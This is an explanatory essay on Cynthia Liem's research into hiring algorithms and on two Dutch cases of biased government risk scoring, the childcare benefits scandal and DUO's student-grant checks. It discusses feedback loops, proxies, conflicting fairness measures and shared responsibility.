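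*Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023), a study of recruiters and job seekers, found that both groups wanted clear job requirements and an assessment of candidates as "whole individuals", and that both worried about losing human contact. Explaining an algorithm can't provide that contact, and in practice neither group may get much of an explanation. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms, describes both applicants and recruiters as dealing with a black box.

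Making an AI system more transparent doesn't always make people happier with it. Liem and colleagues describe two experiments by Markus Langer, one of the chapter's authors, and others. In one, people were less willing to accept an automated interview with a virtual interviewer than a video call with a human, partly because the automated version seemed less transparent. In the other, telling people how an automated interview worked and what it looked for had both good and bad effects on their reactions, even though the first result suggests that more information should help. Liem and colleagues conclude that more transparency may make users more sceptical.

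They distinguish technical details, such as which data a system uses, from why a procedure is relevant to the job. Explaining only the technical details could easily put people off. An applicant who learns that software is counting wrinkled noses has good grounds to trust it less, so lower acceptance can be a sign that the explanation worked.

### Scores as decision support

Liem and colleagues propose using algorithms to help human assessors, not to replace them. Early in hiring, recruiters with hundreds of applications need a rough selection of people worth a closer look. They don't need an exact score for each person, and it may be enough to know that someone is in the upper part of the pool.

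They want the measure of success to match, and the contest's measure did not. A system that rated everybody 0.2 too high would put every applicant in the right order but have an accuracy of only 0.80, lower than the 0.88 from guessing the average, which can't rank anyone. A better test would count how many of the suitable applicants appear in, say, the top quarter. It would still have the same problems with the labels, since somebody has to decide who was suitable.

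The proposal also depends on what recruiters do with the rest of the pool. If they never open the applications below the cut-off, the system has in effect rejected those people. Liem and colleagues suggest letting managers decide how much weight to give personality or cognitive ability, which would give managers more control but wouldn't help applicants whose applications nobody opens. Another of their ideas, using an algorithm to look for bias in an employer's past decisions before building anything on them, carries less risk.

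### "If it works, it just works"

Some machine learning researchers see little need for explanations, because people can't explain their own reasoning very well either and "if it works, it just works". Liem and colleagues answer that rejected applicants do demand reasons, though successful ones seldom do. Liem and colleagues doubt that a list of causes would help rejected applicants much, and suggest giving them feedback on how to do better next time. They also accept that nobody will use a clear model that fails to find good applicants, but think that at some stage a model people can understand may be worth more than another percentage point of accuracy.

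Their reply explains why people want reasons, but it doesn't show that a system that gives none works badly. A more direct answer is that a system "worked" in the contest if its predictions matched the judgments of strangers who had watched 15 seconds of video, and nobody had shown that this helps an employer choose staff. The objection would be much harder to dismiss if a system predicted job performance, as a good flight simulator test does, and did so equally well for different groups.

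### Do psychologists make hiring systems better?

Psychologists can find faults that engineers miss. In *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, a review of ways to reduce bias in hiring algorithms, Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) write that most computer science research on the subject has ignored psychologists' long history of research on bias. They warn against training on biased human ratings. They also point out that structured interviews, which put the same questions to everyone, are meant to assess people's answers. Scoring facial expressions as well therefore adds irrelevant information, and a system that ignores the words leaves out most of what the interview is meant to assess.

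By that standard, Sukma Wicaksana and Liem's system would assess candidates poorly, because most of its features describe the face. The comparison is a little unfair, since the clips weren't structured interviews, but it shows that features can be readable and chosen with psychology in mind without being relevant to a job.

Hickman and colleagues think that using theory to choose what a system measures is "likely a useful approach", but this is a recommendation, not a test result. A proper test would have two teams, one with psychologists and one without, build systems for the same job, and would compare how well each system predicted the later performance of the people hired. The employer would also need to hire some low scorers to find out how they perform.

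More recently, the World Economic Forum (2025) reported that AI interviews in industry raised pass rates at later stages, so recruiters needed 44% fewer human interviews for each successful hire. The AI interviews often took 30 to 40 minutes and were structured, a format personnel psychologists favour because it makes applicants easier to compare. The higher pass rates may be partly due to this structure, but they could also reflect the AI or the patience of applicants willing to sit through the interview. Passing a later interview is a more realistic outcome than a crowdworker's vote, but interviewers still make that judgement before the applicant has done any work.

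## Government algorithms, technical fixes and working across disciplines

Nobody turned down a real applicant because of the contest system, but Dutch government agencies acted on risk scores for years, and the people they selected could lose money they lived on.

### The benefits model

The Dutch state pays working parents part of the cost of childcare. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority accused many of these parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, sometimes over small mistakes. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate frauds.

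From April 2013 to November 2019, officials ran a risk model every month on applications for childcare benefit and rent benefit, just before payment. According to an official analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the model estimated how likely each draft decision was to contain an error. Staff then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand and decided themselves what each applicant was entitled to. New applicants got no money until their review was over.

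The model used about 20 criteria, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021). Some were technical. For rent benefit, one was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because a round figure might mean that the applicant hadn't copied it from the contract. Others described the applicant. The official analysis compares people selected over childcare benefit with everyone who received it:

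| Childcare benefit | Selected | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's average income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Not a Dutch national | 21% | 4% |
| Monthly hours of work needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Median years since the state activated their citizen number | 2 | 28 |

The analysts couldn't work out how much any one criterion mattered, because the criteria affected one another and their weights kept changing. People on low incomes get the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which explains part of the income gap. The use of nationality is harder to excuse, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled it unlawful and discriminatory.

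### From a score to a debt

The benefits agency later studied how its staff had handled these cases. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), it reported almost 93,000 selected applications from just over 80,000 people. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of those applications.

A cut doesn't prove that the application was wrong, so this figure doesn't show that the model was accurate. In a sample of 600 childcare cases picked by the model, staff wrote to 448 applicants for information. Of these, 221 sent no reply or an incomplete one, and only 71 of the 221 got a reminder. For the rest, staff went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. Some of the people counted in the 60–70% may therefore have been entitled to the money but missed a letter.

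People picked by other checks were treated no better. Staff sent reminders to just 14 of the 197 who had not replied fully. The agency found no sign that selection by the model led to harsher handling. Its own staff collected the data, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. Even if the finding is right, it only means the agency was about equally harsh with everyone it checked.

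The repayment rule made this much worse. In an interview published by the University of Amsterdam (2025), one speaker says that parents who could not fully prove they had paid for childcare had to return the entire benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 would owe €10,000.

Only about 5,500 (7%) of the people the model selected are also recognised victims of the scandal. That is far below 26,000, so many victims probably got into trouble some other way. The number of victims is also in doubt. The finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), which cites the newspaper NRC.

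The parliamentary inquiry into the government's fraud policy also looked well beyond the model. The first conclusion of its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), is that wrong choices in designing and carrying out laws laid the basis for much of the misery.

### Liem's explanation, and an admission

In November 2021 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the model had given high risk scores to people on low incomes. Trouw worked closely with Liem and another Delft graduate, Ilyaz Nasrullah, on its in-depth article about the algorithm, according to TU Delft's *The Child Benefit Scandal Through Computer Scientists’ Eyes* (2022). The tax authority defended using income by pointing to a statistical link between income and wrongful applications.

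In *Wat is werkelijk relevant?*, slides that refer back to the Trouw article, Liem (2023) questions the data behind such links. A "good" file could be one that nobody had checked for a long time. "Bad" files came from various sources, some of them dubious, including the tax authority's register of suspected fraud. The scorecard was inspired by credit scoring, and Liem asks whether a bad customer is really the same as a bad file. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, but the tax authority only learned whether a file was good or bad if it checked it.

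She also warns of a feedback loop. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. If staff check 300 applications from A and 100 from B, they will find about 30 errors in A and 10 in B. If they count every unchecked application as error-free, the data will show an error rate of 3% in A and 1% in B. A model trained on these data would rate A as three times as risky as B, so staff would check even more of A. Collecting more data in the same way would strengthen the false pattern.

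She also faults the authority for not clearly distinguishing errors from fraud. A model can be good at finding forms with mistakes without helping officials identify who is lying.

In 2025 Liem told ict-research.nl that explaining the model had been "quite confrontational", because with the information the technologists had, she might have made the same choices, and those choices had made the false accusations worse. This is only one person's guess about what she would have done, but she had spent years studying bad labels. It suggests that teaching engineers to watch for blind spots won't be enough if nobody tells them where the labels came from or how officials will use the scores.

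### What better engineering could have changed

Removing nationality would have been an easy but incomplete fix, because the model also used the age of a person's citizen number. According to the model's documentation, the purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. This is a proxy as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses the term, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected characteristic.

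Random checks would have done more, because they reveal the error rate among people nobody suspects, which breaks the feedback loop. The official analysis recommends random samples and control groups, along with regular contact between the data specialists who build a model and the staff who handle its cases. The agency had no data department when it developed the model.

None of this would have changed the repayment rule. A model that selected every group equally would have spread the same debts over different families, and a more accurate one would still have exposed parents who made small mistakes to ruinous bills. But the model could still do harm, because it helped decide who faced the rule. Officials also used its scores to screen reports of misuse and to choose addresses for joint inspections.

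### Students who lived near their parents

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and checks that they do. Until June 2023 it used a much simpler algorithm to choose whom to check. The algorithm involved no machine learning and added up points for type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then picked students for a home visit by hand, inspectors made the visits, and DUO decided whether each student had misused the grant. DUO's internal investigation, *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), includes an analysis by Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

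Journalists reported in June 2023 that lawyers had represented 376 students in such cases, of whom 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. Students who find a lawyer may differ from the rest, so the share among all students checked may be different. DUO was still alarmed enough by the figure to stop using the algorithm and check students at random.

By DUO's own measure, the old method had worked well. Checks found misuse by 38.9% of the students selected in 2014, compared with 3.6% of those in a random sample that year. At those rates, finding 100 cases would take about 260 targeted checks or about 2,800 random ones. Targeting therefore spares many honest students a visit, but the honest students it does select may come mostly from a few groups. Both percentages also depend on inspectors and officials having judged cases correctly.

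The evidence for the individual criteria was thin. The random samples in 2014 and 2017 contained 387 and 293 students, so the misuse rates of 3.6% and 3.8% amount to about 14 and 11 people. Algorithm Audit found too little support for using age or type of education. Some distances were consistently linked with misuse, but DUO in effect counted distance twice. Students registered within 2 km of their parents got more home visits than their scores warranted, probably because staff had work instructions to look for them.

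The internal investigation could not measure bias by migration background because DUO did not have the data. *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) confirms that in March 2024 investigators established that there had been indirect discrimination. Some groups, including students with a migration background, were disproportionately likely to be checked. The government apologised and later decided to reverse the financial penalties.

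New data from Statistics Netherlands then suggested that the bias was stronger than the accountancy firm PwC had found for the ministry. An internal ministry note, *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer (NSC) over de discriminerende vooringenomenheid*, adds that the bias seemed to extend to the home visits. If so, some of the "misuse" behind the 38.9% is doubtful too.

### Liem's part in the DUO investigation

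DUO appointed Liem independent director of the internal investigation in November 2023, on a part-time secondment. Much of the research was already well advanced by then, and Liem wrote in her closing letter that she had not really directed its content. She reviewed the results, talked to staff and outside advisers, and made recommendations.

She found no explicit or direct intent to discriminate, but stressed that the available data could not refute the students' stories either. She called linking DUO's records to data on migration background "essential". She also supported DUO's plan to concentrate on learning rather than research the past in more depth. Her support for that plan looks less wise in hindsight, given what other investigators soon established, although the kind of data she had pressed for revealed how strong the bias was.

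Her most distinctive advice was to discuss what DUO's staff regarded as a normal way to live. Families and cultures differ in how close adult children stay to their parents, and a student who moves two streets away may still have moved out. A sociologist or a student might raise the question of what is normal, which measuring accuracy would not bring up.

The case also complicates Liem's view that trustworthy AI needs domain experts. She points out that human experts had named the risk indicators and that the algorithm merely automated them. DUO had therefore listened to domain experts, whose assumptions were part of the problem, but not enough to the people it was checking. Even the advisory council for the investigation at first lacked experts on diversity and had few members with a migration background.

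### What fairness tests are good for

These cases don't count against technical fairness methods. Lawyers' stories could raise suspicion, but it took a statistical comparison to show that the checks fell disproportionately on certain groups. If anyone at the benefits agency had routinely compared the people selected for checks with everyone else, the difference in nationality would have been obvious within months.

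But Liem warned DUO that there is no simple standard test of fairness, because different tests capture different ideas of it and cannot all be met at once. An invented example shows why:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misusing the grant | 40 | 20 |
| Checked | 50 | 25 |
| Misuse found | 20 | 10 |
| Honest students checked | 30 of 960 (3.1%) | 15 of 980 (1.5%) |

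In both groups the checks catch half of those misusing the grant, and 40% of checks find misuse. The groups get equal treatment by those standards, but an honest student in A is twice as likely to get a visit as one in B. DUO could even this out by checking fewer honest students in A or more in B, but then the share of checks that find misuse would differ. Mathematics can show that these standards conflict, but somebody still has to choose between them. Liem wants DUO to make that choice with the ministry, people with personal experience of the checks and others involved.

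Liem does not want random checks to continue forever. She suggested studying the cases of misuse that neither staff nor the old profile would have suspected. She thought DUO might later return to some risk modelling if it could show the model was effective and prevent discriminatory effects.

### Who is responsible

In the chapter on hiring, Liem and colleagues argue that machine learning experts, domain experts and those who deploy a system share responsibility for it. No one group could have prevented all the harm from the benefits model, for example. Its builders could have asked where the labels came from, caseworkers knew how often people failed to answer letters, and managers controlled what happened after a high score.

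Each group may blame the other two. Liem's advice to DUO partly addresses this risk, because she wanted someone with a view of the whole process to be clearly responsible for any fairness test. In the benefits scandal, that person would also have needed the power to stop the model, and parliament would still have had to deal with the law.

### Learning each other's trade

Liem and colleagues want computer scientists to learn psychometrics, psychologists to learn machine learning, and universities to teach practical skills in both. To catch flaws like those in the video contest, a computer scientist might learn to test whether a set of ratings predicts anything outside the dataset, and a psychologist might learn to spot when the same person appears in both the training and test data.

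Liem has started on this at her own university. According to her biography on the website of CPDP, a data protection conference, she played a major role in developing compulsory master's courses on responsible computer science and responsible AI. It is an open question whether graduates of such courses build better systems. The Dutch cases also required knowledge of benefits law and casework, which neither discipline teaches, so they are more direct evidence for involving domain experts and affected people than for involving psychologists.

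### Reviewing a paper in pieces

Researchers who do combine fields have trouble getting their work checked. Liem and Demetriou (2023), in *Treat societally impactful scientific insights as open-source software artifacts*, point out that a reviewer from one discipline can thoroughly assess only the parts within their expertise. For a paper on hiring software, a psychologist could judge the personality questions and a machine learning researcher the model, but checking the claim that the model measures personality requires both kinds of expertise. In transdisciplinary research, which also involves people outside universities, it is even less clear who should judge the work.

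Their remedy comes from open-source software, where programmers submit small changes and colleagues review each one before it joins the main version. Researchers could likewise send the questionnaire to one reviewer and the statistical analysis to another while both can still be fixed. Software teams also keep a history of who changed what and when. In science, such a history would let authors correct an error openly without withdrawing the whole paper, and would preserve studies with disappointing results that now tend to go unpublished.

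The same history could credit contributors whom a list of authors leaves out, such as a recruiter who spotted a bad label or an outsider who reported a fault.

The proposal has had little testing. Liem and Demetriou had tried an early prototype with bachelor's students, and they say they are not software engineering researchers. Reviewing a paper in small units also carries a risk, because every unit can pass while the argument joining them fails. Programmers test how the parts of a program work together, and someone would similarly need to judge a scientific paper as a whole.

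### Psychology's own failures

Many well-known psychological findings have failed to replicate, so psychology may seem an odd place to send engineers for rigour. Liem and Demetriou acknowledge the problem, and note similar failures in cancer biology and growing worries about machine learning. They also point out that psychologists responded with five large "Many Labs" projects, in which teams in many places repeated published experiments to see whether the results held up.

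That is a fair argument for using psychologists' methods of checking, but not for trusting their findings. An engineer can test for reliability and validity without believing any theory of personality. The methods don't guarantee good work either, since psychologists had most of them while they were publishing results that failed to replicate.

### Cost, delay and disagreement

All this takes time. Liem and Demetriou admit that open science takes a lot of resources and is "so far under-rewarded", and a researcher who needs publications to keep a job has little reason to spend months documenting mistakes. At DUO, a council of 16 advisers met only a few times because the agency did not want to overburden them, and several told Liem they could have contributed more. Extensive consultation would be absurd for a playlist recommender, but when a system can take away someone's income, a few months'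 delay seems better than years of repairing the damage.

Involving more people won't make them agree. Some DUO staff felt that random checks left too little room for their expertise, while an honest student might prefer such checks to a profile that singles out people like them. Liem and Demetriou describe many social problems as "wicked", meaning that people disagree about what the problem is, and solutions can only be better or worse, not simply right. Consultation can show a minister what the choice involves and who will be worse off, but the minister still has to decide.

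Liem concluded from her time at Google that companies have few incentives to look for blind spots, and she thinks publicly funded researchers have a duty to take a broader view. But these researchers can't easily repeat a large company's experiments because they lack the computing power and the data. Liem and Demetriou therefore call for joint investment in shared computing.

Publicly funded organisations can still have bad incentives. Both Dutch agencies were public bodies. Liem's slides list the "fraud business case", the idea that fighting fraud should pay for itself, among the causes of the benefits scandal. An agency that counts every repayment as a saving has an incentive not to check whether it demanded any of them by mistake.
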